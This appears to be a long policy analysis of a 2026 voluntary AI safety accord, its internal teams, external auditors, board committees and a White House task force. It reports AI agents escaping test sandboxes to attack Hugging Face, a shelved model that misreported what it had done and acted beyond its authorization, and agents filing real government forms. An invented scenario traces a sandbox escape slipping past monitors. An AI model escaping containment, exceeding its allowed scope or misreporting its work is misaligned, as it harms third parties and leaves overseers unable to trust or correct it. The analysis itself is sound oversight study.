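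For OpenAI, the accord adds little to monitoring. It mainly turns an internal check on the controls into a standing promise. OpenAI can rewrite its own framework whenever it likes, as it was doing in August. Abandoning the accord, which its president signed at the White House, would be more embarrassing, but the text is so general that the company could weaken most of the controls in the table without contradicting it.

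Even the August controls soon proved inadequate. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that new safeguards had failed to keep its latest models off the internet, and that a review had found earlier unauthorized connections that nobody had noticed at the time. *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes this in a detailed account of a New York Times investigation into OpenAI's security.

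Three other signatories, Google, Anthropic and Meta, have disclosed that their models attacked outside systems. Including OpenAI, four of the six companies had failures in their controls before they signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, blamed OpenAI's incidents on poor security and careless training, but added that the other companies were not much better.

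A common minimum could therefore be useful, especially if it forces the weakest company to catch up. But a company such as Meta or xAI could set up an excellent checking team or merely rename an existing one, and outsiders could not tell which it had done.

### The canceled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the day before the signing, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, and that the company decided to concentrate on making later, more capable models safer.

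Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, in that it did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done. Jain said it was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", going ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

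In this case, the process worked much as the first two layers are supposed to. Staff tested the model's alignment, compared the results with those of an earlier model, and raised the problem with people who could act on it. OpenAI gave up a product that was days or weeks from launch. Zeff calls this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety, and it is good evidence that internal controls can lead a company to give up something valuable.

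The decision came before the accord, so the accord deserves no credit for it. The timing was also unusual, because another scandal would have been very damaging after the hack and the disclosures that followed. A company's decision to cancel a model would be more reassuring if the public were not paying attention and a rival were about to release a better one.

Canceling a release also protects customers more than it protects anyone else. The model behind most of the Hugging Face hack did its damage from inside OpenAI, which never meant to release it. Jain acknowledged to reporters that development has to be safe inside the company as well as in products. A model that goes beyond its instructions and misreports its work is also risky for the engineers who test it. They have to check the logs because they cannot rely on the model's account of what it did.

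### The warnings before the hack

A much worse example from the same company came out the next day. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman, reported that two employees had written to top executives months before the hack. They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, either to gauge how advanced they were or to keep them secure. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company took no extra precautions.

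The two employees are anonymous, but the reporters saw the emails, and OpenAI's own technical account supports the substance of their complaint because the monitors did not run on the July tests. It is less certain that acting on their complaint would have prevented the hack. The company might have added the wrong monitoring, or responded to its alarms as it did on 27 June.

Executives at a large company receive many warnings from staff, and after a disaster people remember the ones that came true. Most of these warnings, like the monitor's alarms, may lead nowhere. But this warning was unusually easy to check, because someone only had to find out which tests the monitors covered. An internal team with access to that list could have done so quickly, which is the best argument for the accord's second layer.

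The harder problem is getting executives to act on the team's findings. OpenAI's executives replied to the warning but chose to keep to the schedule. Under the accord, the same executives would decide how much power the internal team has. Employees said that Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many everyday security decisions, while Altman was not deeply involved, according to 凤凰网. When the story came out, Brockman was at the White House signing the promise to empower such a team.

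OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was committed to security and took every report seriously. He said it had internal channels for raising concerns and had slowed some development while it strengthened its research and testing. He conceded that it needed to improve its practices faster. These channels do not address the complaint, because the two employees had reached the top executives. They needed someone obliged to investigate and able to delay the test.

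Outside researchers described a similar experience. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had used an Anthropic model to find a way into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey disparaged the effort in a shared chat channel and later apologized, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose all of a ChatGPT user's private conversations to an attacker who had already compromised the user's device. The report sat in OpenAI's official program until the foundation's Patrick Wardle contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. They responded promptly, and OpenAI fixed the flaw.

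These were ordinary software flaws, which the accord's clauses on models barely cover. They are still relevant to its second layer, because a control is unreliable if it works only when the person reporting a fault has friends inside the company.

A dispute began around the time of the signing over OpenAI's firing of Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They alleged that the company had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also reports their fear that OpenAI might retreat from a recent safety commitment. The company denied both claims and said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information.

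The public evidence does not show who is right. Either way, the next employee who notices that a monitor is off has to consider what happened to these three, and the accord does not protect staff who report a problem.

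## Outside auditors and board committees

The two OpenAI employees who warned about unmonitored tests took their complaint to the executives who wanted those tests finished on time. The accord's third and fourth layers are an external auditor and a committee of independent directors, who have less to lose from a delay. The auditor separately assesses whether a company's controls work. The committee receives findings from the auditor and the company's own teams, and has to make sure the problems get fixed.

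### What an auditor needs to see

Most outside testing of AI models used to happen shortly before release, when a company would give evaluators a nearly finished model to find out what it could do. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in roughly this way. METR relied largely on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

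An assessment like this may reveal a dangerous ability, but it comes too late to catch a model that misbehaves during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published on the day of the signing, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face hack. Apollo, which tests models for deception, adds that much of the risk depends on a developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. A model may also behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested.

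The accord calls for the auditor to examine a company's controls, which is a better target than that of the older kind of testing. To do this well, an auditor would need the list of tests and training runs that the monitors cover, the record of alarms, versions of the model from different stages of training, and conversations with the engineers. The accord guarantees none of these, so a company could arguably comply by giving the auditor only a slide presentation and an office tour.

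The accord's only standard for the auditor to apply is whether the controls work as intended. OpenAI's monitors, for example, did not run on the tests that led to the July hack. If OpenAI never intended them to cover those tests, they met this standard. A good auditor would still object, but OpenAI could reply that the objection went beyond the accord.

A more demanding standard would be hard to write at present. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" is premature, because companies do not make standardized safety claims that an outsider could verify. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests.

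At a conference in October, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators use different methods, so their results are hard to compare. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also reports her point that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss what it can do with better software around it.

### How financial audits work

Congress dealt with a similar problem in 2002, after accounting frauds brought down Enron and WorldCom. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act divides the checking of a public company's accounts among three groups:

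1. Management assesses the company's controls over its financial reporting every year, and the chief executive and finance chief personally certify the accounts.
2. At larger companies, an outside accounting firm tests the same controls and gives its own opinion, which the company must publish.
3. An audit committee of independent directors hires the accounting firm, sets its fee and oversees its work. The committee must also give employees a way to report accounting problems anonymously.

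The accord follows nearly the same outline, but it leaves out most of the rules that make the outline work in finance.

| Support for the auditor | Financial audit of a large US public company | AI audit under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A recognized framework for internal controls and detailed auditing standards | Controls "operating as intended" |
| Qualifications | Licensed accountants at a firm registered with a federal oversight board | None specified |
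| Selection and fee | The independent audit committee decides both; the company pays | Left to the company |
| Independence | No shares in the client, limits on other work for it, a new lead partner every five years | The word "independent" |
| Access | Federal law forbids company officers to mislead the auditor | Whatever the company agrees to |
| Publication | The auditor's opinion is public | No requirement |
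| Checks on the auditor | The oversight board inspects audit firms and can punish them | None |

Companies also pay for their own financial audits, so payment alone does not make an AI audit worthless. But an accounting firm that approves false accounts can lose its registration, while an AI evaluator that approves weak controls mainly risks its reputation. An accountant can also hurt a client by refusing to give a clean opinion, because investors and lenders expect one, whereas customers do not yet refuse to buy from an AI company because of a poor evaluation.

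Financial audits also fail. The accounting firm KPMG gave Silicon Valley Bank a clean opinion two weeks before the bank collapsed in March 2023. Federal Reserve supervisors had already found many of the bank's weaknesses, but 31 of their findings were still unresolved when it failed, even though they had legal powers over the bank. No AI evaluator has such powers over the companies that signed the accord.

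### METR's access to Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions both the accord and Amodei's earlier promise of embedded evaluators, so the company links the arrangement to the accord. But the accord probably deserves little of the credit, because Amodei made his promise 17 days before the signing and it went much further than the accord requires.

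The most detailed press account of the terms is in Japanese. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six people from METR, a third-party evaluator, have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. They can observe training and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks.

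Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. It withholds the architectural details because evaluators also work with its competitors and could leak them by accident. The company considers these details seldom relevant to risk and can approve exceptions. The six are also kept separate from the rest of METR.

METR can publish its analysis of risks, incidents and safeguards without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can still require redactions in categories it set in advance, and it has the final say on whether a passage belongs in one of them. METR can also tell readers what access it had. Anthropic's other evaluators get less information and have more limited rights to publish.

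An older METR review shows that the wording of the terms may matter less than how a company uses them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew on an internal report, without the new access. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. The review was critical, as 春夏冬's summary makes clear. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because the safeguards were good. METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably detect a high risk, and it wanted people to test the company's monitoring fully by trying to get around it.

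METR next assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. This time, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it listed what it could and could not discuss.

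METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of 2024 and most of 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British parliament's business committee, asked Anthropic why parts of METR's report had been redacted. White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers (White 2026). Anthropic would not give the committee the full report, and White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

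The explanation is plausible, because publishing instructions for faster AI research is unlikely to make AI safer. But secrecy on this subject also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell whether a particular cut was made for safety or for competitive reasons.

Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, and METR has at least shown that it will disagree with the company it is reviewing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. Readers of Anthropic's report alone would not have known that this was an open question.

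### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic defines independent evaluators as those that own no shares in the company they assess and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR was not paid for its assessment of Mythos 5.1, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company to count as independent. METR accepts free use of AI models, which is worth a lot of money, and acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also traces a $10 million grant to METR back through a program at the research organization RAND to a charity whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but admits having no proof that anyone intended the money for METR.

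Gyges published this essay in September, before METR's critical reviews came out, and those reviews are evidence against the idea that METR would be lenient with its friends. The essay's points about size and power are harder to answer. METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and six visitors cannot follow everything that happens there. Anthropic could also end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government examiners because it dislikes their findings.

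Anthropic's deal with the consulting company Accenture avoids the problem of size but creates a more obvious one, because Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

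Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but the team doing this work may not be. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them.

Even a narrow review can involve a lot of work. A third evaluator, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, examined only the section on chemical and biological risks in an earlier Anthropic report. It received the unedited report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 of its follow-up questions over two months.

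### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own program on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the company presents the program as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible but points out that the company did not mention Altman's stronger September promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

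Besides METR and Apollo Research, OpenAI chose Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, each with its own task.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
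| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of the monitors, has preliminary agreement |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar conduct | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

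METR's assessment could uncover failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers training, tests and use inside the company, including the stage of development at which the Hugging Face hack took place. Goodfire's work is more like ordinary contracting, as Mowshowitz remarks, because its main readers are the people it is helping. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

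The published terms for outside evaluators are better than OpenAI's old ones. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), evaluators needed the company's written approval before publishing their work. OpenAI also offered them payment that did not depend on their results, which some declined. Transluce now has editorial control over its report and takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, even if that information supports a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable.

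Transluce's access is still considerably restricted. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Its staff will be able to study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may not publish results about it. The model behind most of the Hugging Face hack was also internal, so if another one like it was misbehaving, the public could not learn this from Transluce's report.

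NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it independently. It can disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

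A company has fair reasons to stop outsiders from publishing employees' rumors about its secrets. But an employee with a safety complaint is unlikely to want the employer involved before speaking to an evaluator. Under these rules, an evaluator might never hear a warning like the one OpenAI's two employees sent.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

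### The other four companies

Before the accord, Google and Meta took part with Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot of outside assessment in February and March, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their chains of thought. METR used this access to assess the risk from misaligned agents working inside the companies. Nvidia and xAI did not take part.

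It is unclear whether Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI has appointed an external auditor since signing. The accord does not require companies to announce an appointment, so any of them could have hired an auditor without disclosing it. An Illinois law will require annual audits of large developers starting in 2028.

### What the board committee is supposed to do

Zuckerberg promised at the signing that all the companies' boards would "independently review the reports that come from the auditors", Rugaber and colleagues report. That falls short of layer four, which also requires the committee to ensure that problems get fixed. The committee can do this only if executives have to follow its orders.

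The committee also has less power than a Sarbanes-Oxley audit committee, which chooses the company's auditor. Under the accord, executives can choose the evaluator, negotiate what it may see and send its report to the directors. The accord does not stop a company from letting its committee make these decisions, and doing so would be an easy way to make layer three more independent.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the clearest candidate for this role. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025, the committee can halt the release of a model. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee, which will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. This arrangement is close to what layer four describes.

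But OpenAI already had this committee when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The committee's power to halt a release was of little use because nobody planned to release the model. The two employees had sent their warning to executives, and a committee that meets only occasionally relies on others to tell it about problems.

### Who controls the directors

American stock exchanges generally treat directors as independent if they do not work for the company and have no other relationship with it that would compromise their judgment. Who elected the directors is not part of the test, so a director elected by the founder's votes can be legally independent if they have no other ties to the company.

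| Company | Possible committee | Control over the board |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Audit and risk committee, or privacy committee | Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes |
| Alphabet (Google) | Audit committee, or the risk and compliance committee it agreed to create in 2025 | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have slightly more than half the votes |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Unclear | Musk has a large majority of the votes |
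| Anthropic | Unclear | A trust elects most directors |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors |
| Nvidia | Audit committee | Ordinary shareholders; Huang owns less than 4% |

At Meta and SpaceX, the person who signed the accord can decide who sits on the committee that checks compliance with it. Suppose Meta's committee wanted to stop a training run that Zuckerberg wanted to continue. The directors would be legally required to act in the company's interests, and Zuckerberg could not cast their votes. But he could replace them at the next election, and they would know this when they voted. Most directors would probably talk to him privately first, so a public confrontation might never happen even if the committee was worried.

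Meta has experience with a stronger design, the independent privacy committee required by the Federal Trade Commission's 2019 settlement with Facebook, as the company was then called. An independent nominating committee was to choose the members, and only a supermajority could remove them. The arrangement was meant to limit Zuckerberg's control over privacy decisions. The companies could copy it for AI safety without waiting for a law, but Facebook accepted it as part of a settlement that also included a $5 billion fine.

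Google differs slightly because Pichai, who signed the accord, does not control Alphabet's votes. A committee that opposed him could appeal to Page and Brin, but it would still depend on two founders with strong reasons to want Google's AI to succeed.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of its board. A safety committee made up of those directors would not depend on Amodei for their seats, so it would be more independent than a committee at Meta could be.

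A board without a controlling founder is not necessarily strong either. Altman held no controlling stake in OpenAI when its directors dismissed him in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. Independence from the chief executive also does not give directors a reason to put the public ahead of the share price. Nvidia's directors answer to ordinary shareholders, who have done extremely well from the growth of AI and may not welcome a committee that slows it down.

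### One escaped agent and four layers

In this invented example, an AI agent is taking a difficult programming test in a sandbox. It finds a flaw in a server that supplies software, gets onto the internet and uses a leaked password to enter a university's computing cluster. It spends 40 minutes searching the cluster for the answer, then returns to the sandbox and finishes the test. The board committee can't act until news of this reaches it through the company, and there are ten points where the news could stop.

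**Internal controls**

1. The monitor does not cover this test, so there is no alarm.
2. The monitor raises an alarm, but a tired reviewer has seen hundreds of false ones that day and dismisses it.
3. An engineer investigates, repairs the server and records a network fault. The university does not appear in the record.

**The internal team**

4. The team reviews every incident that staff have labeled as misconduct by a model. It never opens the file on the network fault.
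5. The team finds the file in a random sample and wants similar tests to stop. The head of research replies that the engineer has already fixed the server, and the team has no power to insist.

**The external auditor**

6. The company has asked the auditor to examine its largest training run, and this test was not part of it.
7. An engineer mentions the incident to the auditor over lunch. The company declines to confirm the story, and the auditor cannot prove it from the records it is allowed to see.
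8. The auditor finds proof, but the agent was running an internal model. The public report can mention only that the company removed an important finding.

**The board committee**

9. The directors receive the full account on page 140 of the papers for their quarterly meeting. The summary on page 2 refers to "one containment event, resolved".
10. A director reads page 140, and the committee asks the company to stop all similar tests until the monitors cover them. The chief executive, who controls most of the votes, thinks this is excessive. The committee settles for a progress report in three months.

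The report does not have to get past all ten. An auditor with good access might discover an incident that the internal team missed, which is the main advantage of having both. Suppose 200 such incidents happen, company staff correctly recognize 140, and the internal team passes half of those to the committee, so the directors hear about 70. If an auditor with separate access to the records then finds half of the 70 that the team left out, the directors hear about 105.

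An auditor who sees only the internal team's reports cannot add any of those 35. To find the 60 incidents that nobody at the company recognized, the auditor would have to search the original logs of the agents' actions, as OpenAI's own staff eventually had to do after July.

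## The federal Super Intelligence Force

The accord gives the government no role in any of its four layers. Within a week of the signing, though, Trump named an official to lead AI policy, as he had promised. The status of his other idea, a board of about ten people to watch over the industry, is less clear.

### The members

On Sunday 4 October, Trump announced on social media that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton's office coordinates the CIA, the National Security Agency and the country's other intelligence agencies. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three more officials:

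- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection regulator
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles the government's hiring and staffing policy

The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

Early accounts differed on who led the force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) named Ferguson and Clayton as its leaders and listed the vice president, the defense secretary, the Treasury secretary and David Sacks as other members. By December, Clayton was the chair and Ferguson, Michael and Kupor were vice chairs, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

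That makes eight people. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, have also taken part in the work, so the Force may be the board of about ten that Trump had in mind. But the Associated Press account of his announcement doesn't connect the two, and he does not appear to have appointed a separate board since. Everyone named to the Force serves or has served in Trump's administration, though a board set up to watch the companies could have included independent scientists or critics of the industry.

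The Force's stated purpose also changed between the driveway remarks and the announcement. Trump now wanted it to make sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", while protecting Americans' interests and improving their lives. Clayton had described much the same two aims to The Wall Street Journal the day before, saying that the country should stay ahead and that the interests of the American people should come first, according to Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). Those aims conflict whenever a company wants to continue a training run that its monitors cannot properly cover. Trump did not explain which aim would take priority. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out that he had not said what powers the Force would have either.

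### The charter and its deadline

The Force's main task is to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI, in which it must also determine the federal government's responsibilities. Determining them is the hard part, because the accord makes each company responsible for the safety of its own technology and the administration had not agreed on what remained for the government to do. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described the Cabinet factions that the Force had to reconcile as "fiercely divided".

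The Force is also supposed to prevent "overregulation", as AFP reported in *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). This goal seems to be mainly about future rules rather than removing existing ones. It has no legal effect on Congress or the states, which can regulate AI whatever a White House charter contains. It also leaves room for some new federal rules, since almost everyone opposes excessive regulation, including people who want more rules.

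Still, it biases the inquiry, because the officials who are supposed to work out how much the government should do have begun with a warning against doing too much. The reported aims include no warning against doing too little, although the summer's incidents are better evidence of that mistake.

Trump promised that the Force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, providers of critical infrastructure (such as power and water companies) and AI companies. This is a broader group than the one he had lunch with on 29 September. As reported by the Associated Press, the list does not include state governments, which have written much of the binding American law on frontier models. The reported promise also does not commit the Force to holding public hearings or publishing what it hears, so the Force could count both a letter from a consumer group and a long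 meeting with a chief executive as consultation.

The report is due on 12 February 2027. Clayton announced a limit of 120 days, and Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the count began when the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on Thursday 15 October. The start date had been uncertain for a while, and counting from Trump's announcement on 4 October would have made the report due on 1 February.

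### The demand for incident reports

The Force took its first action before it had met or adopted a charter. On 9 October, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) revealed that the administration was demanding incident reports from AI companies after Anthropic disclosed incidents involving government systems.

Anthropic's agents had filed 20 applications for nonimmigrant visas, the kind that tourists and students use, on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The agents were supposed to practice in a simulated environment, but it failed to load, and the forms they filed were incomplete, according to Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026). The State Department had not processed any of them when the error came to light. In another test, an agent sent a made-up homicide report to Philadelphia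 authorities, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic has since changed how it runs its evaluations.

These incidents did far less damage than the Hugging Face hack. The agents did not have to break into anything to apply for a visa, because anyone can fill in a public web form. But a false report of a killing can send police to someone's door. The August applications also suggest that nobody had fixed the fault behind the May incident.

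Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. It came ten days after the signing of an accord that did not require a company to tell anyone outside about an incident, and it partly fills that gap. The details are still vague:

| Question | The Force's demand |
|---|---|
| What must companies report? | "Rogue behavior" involving their products, including unauthorized actions by agents |
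| To whom? | The federal government, through a system that Michael is to build |
| How fast? | Immediately, with no limit in hours or days |
| What else must they do? | Fix the problem at once and cooperate with law enforcement |
| What if they refuse? | No announced penalty |

In Gold's account, companies report any instance of rogue behavior. Taken literally, that could cover most of the tens of thousands of incidents that came to light in September, down to failed attempts to leave a sandbox. The officials who read the reports would be overwhelmed, like a monitoring team that gets too many false alarms. In practice, companies will leave out most of these incidents, and each company will choose its own threshold for reporting until the Force sets one.

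Michael's system is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) reported in mid-October that Michael had yet to build it.

An early warning to the government also may not reach the victim. Suppose an agent being tested at one of the six companies gets into a hospital's scheduling system. An immediate report to Michael's office would let the government look for similar intrusions elsewhere, but it would help the hospital only if an official or the company then alerted the hospital. The reported demand does not clearly require either of them to do so.

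The Force's leaders told the companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", nor would late notification or inadequate repairs. Cross reports that the administration called the requirement "not optional". But a president's task force cannot create a legal duty without a law authorizing it, and Congress had not passed one for AI incidents. State laws that do require reports set deadlines.

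The demand may still change what companies do, because they want the administration's goodwill and several of them sell to the government. The part about cooperating with law enforcement has more force than the rest, because police and prosecutors can also get court orders. Federal law makes it a crime to lie knowingly to the government about a matter within its authority, so a company that reports an incident has a strong reason to report it truthfully. The weak point is that a company could keep quiet or decide that a particular incident was not "rogue".

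### Two meetings

At the meeting on 15 October, the Force commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an outside panel that advises the White House. Gold lists the report's three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The third is closest to the accord, because it covers whether companies can control their models and who is responsible when they cannot.

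Clayton told CNBC the next day that the Force had also set up protocols and various committees, according to Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). Clayton and Cairncross took charge of a working group on the accord. Stan, citing Bloomberg and a White House account of the meeting, reports that officials did not discuss any new laws or rules. That is not damning for a first meeting, since the Force had only just ordered the study that any rules might draw on.

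On 3 December, 49 days into the 120-day period, the Force's leaders met representatives of all six signatory companies and agreed on dates for the accord's promises, which until then had none.

| Date | What each company agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit must finish |
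| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Who decides what the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance | Whether the meeting must happen, and who learns the result |

Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), judged that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. It does, because a company with no auditor could previously say it was still looking for one, and from January it no longer can. The deadlines also apply to Nvidia, which has now agreed to hire an auditor, though it is unclear what the auditor will examine.

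The pledges are still voluntary, as Stan stresses, and some are modest. In September the companies promised to put controls in place, but by December 31 they only have to produce a plan for them. The board committees only have to "aim" to meet by the end of January. Of the five commitments, only the roadmap involves an announcement, so a company could hire an auditor on time without the public learning who the auditor is.

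The accord's line about hacking refers to "unintended ways", but the White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, uses "unexpected ways". Whoever drafted the statement may not have meant anything by the change, but it may cause trouble later because the controls are meant for conduct such as an agent trying to get out of a test, which a company could hardly call unexpected after the past summer.

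Timing is a bigger problem for the Force's own report, because the Force will probably have to tell the president whether self-oversight is enough when most of what it can examine is plans. An auditor who starts on 31 December will have about six weeks before 12 February, while Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI is due to last four months. Some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's evaluators began earlier and may have findings by then, but a newly hired auditor at Meta or xAI could hardly have finished anything substantial.

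### Whether the Force supervises the accord

*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) describes the Force as the body meant to put the accord into operation. It has done some of that work. It has a working group, and it has brought the companies together and got them to accept dates. To supervise the companies, the Force would also need to check whether they had kept their promises and be able to act if they had not.

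The Force has no announced right to see the audits. The findings still go to each company's board committee, and none of the December commitments requires companies to give the government a copy. That committee also reviews the company's compliance with the accord. A company might voluntarily show Clayton its auditor's report, and is more likely to do so if the report is favorable.

The force also has no evident power to demand documents. A president can tell his officials to work together, but that does not give the group legal powers that none of its members already had. Ferguson's FTC can compel companies to hand over information and can act against deceptive promises, but those powers belong to the commission, which would have to use them under its own rules. The director of national intelligence has no general authority to regulate American companies.

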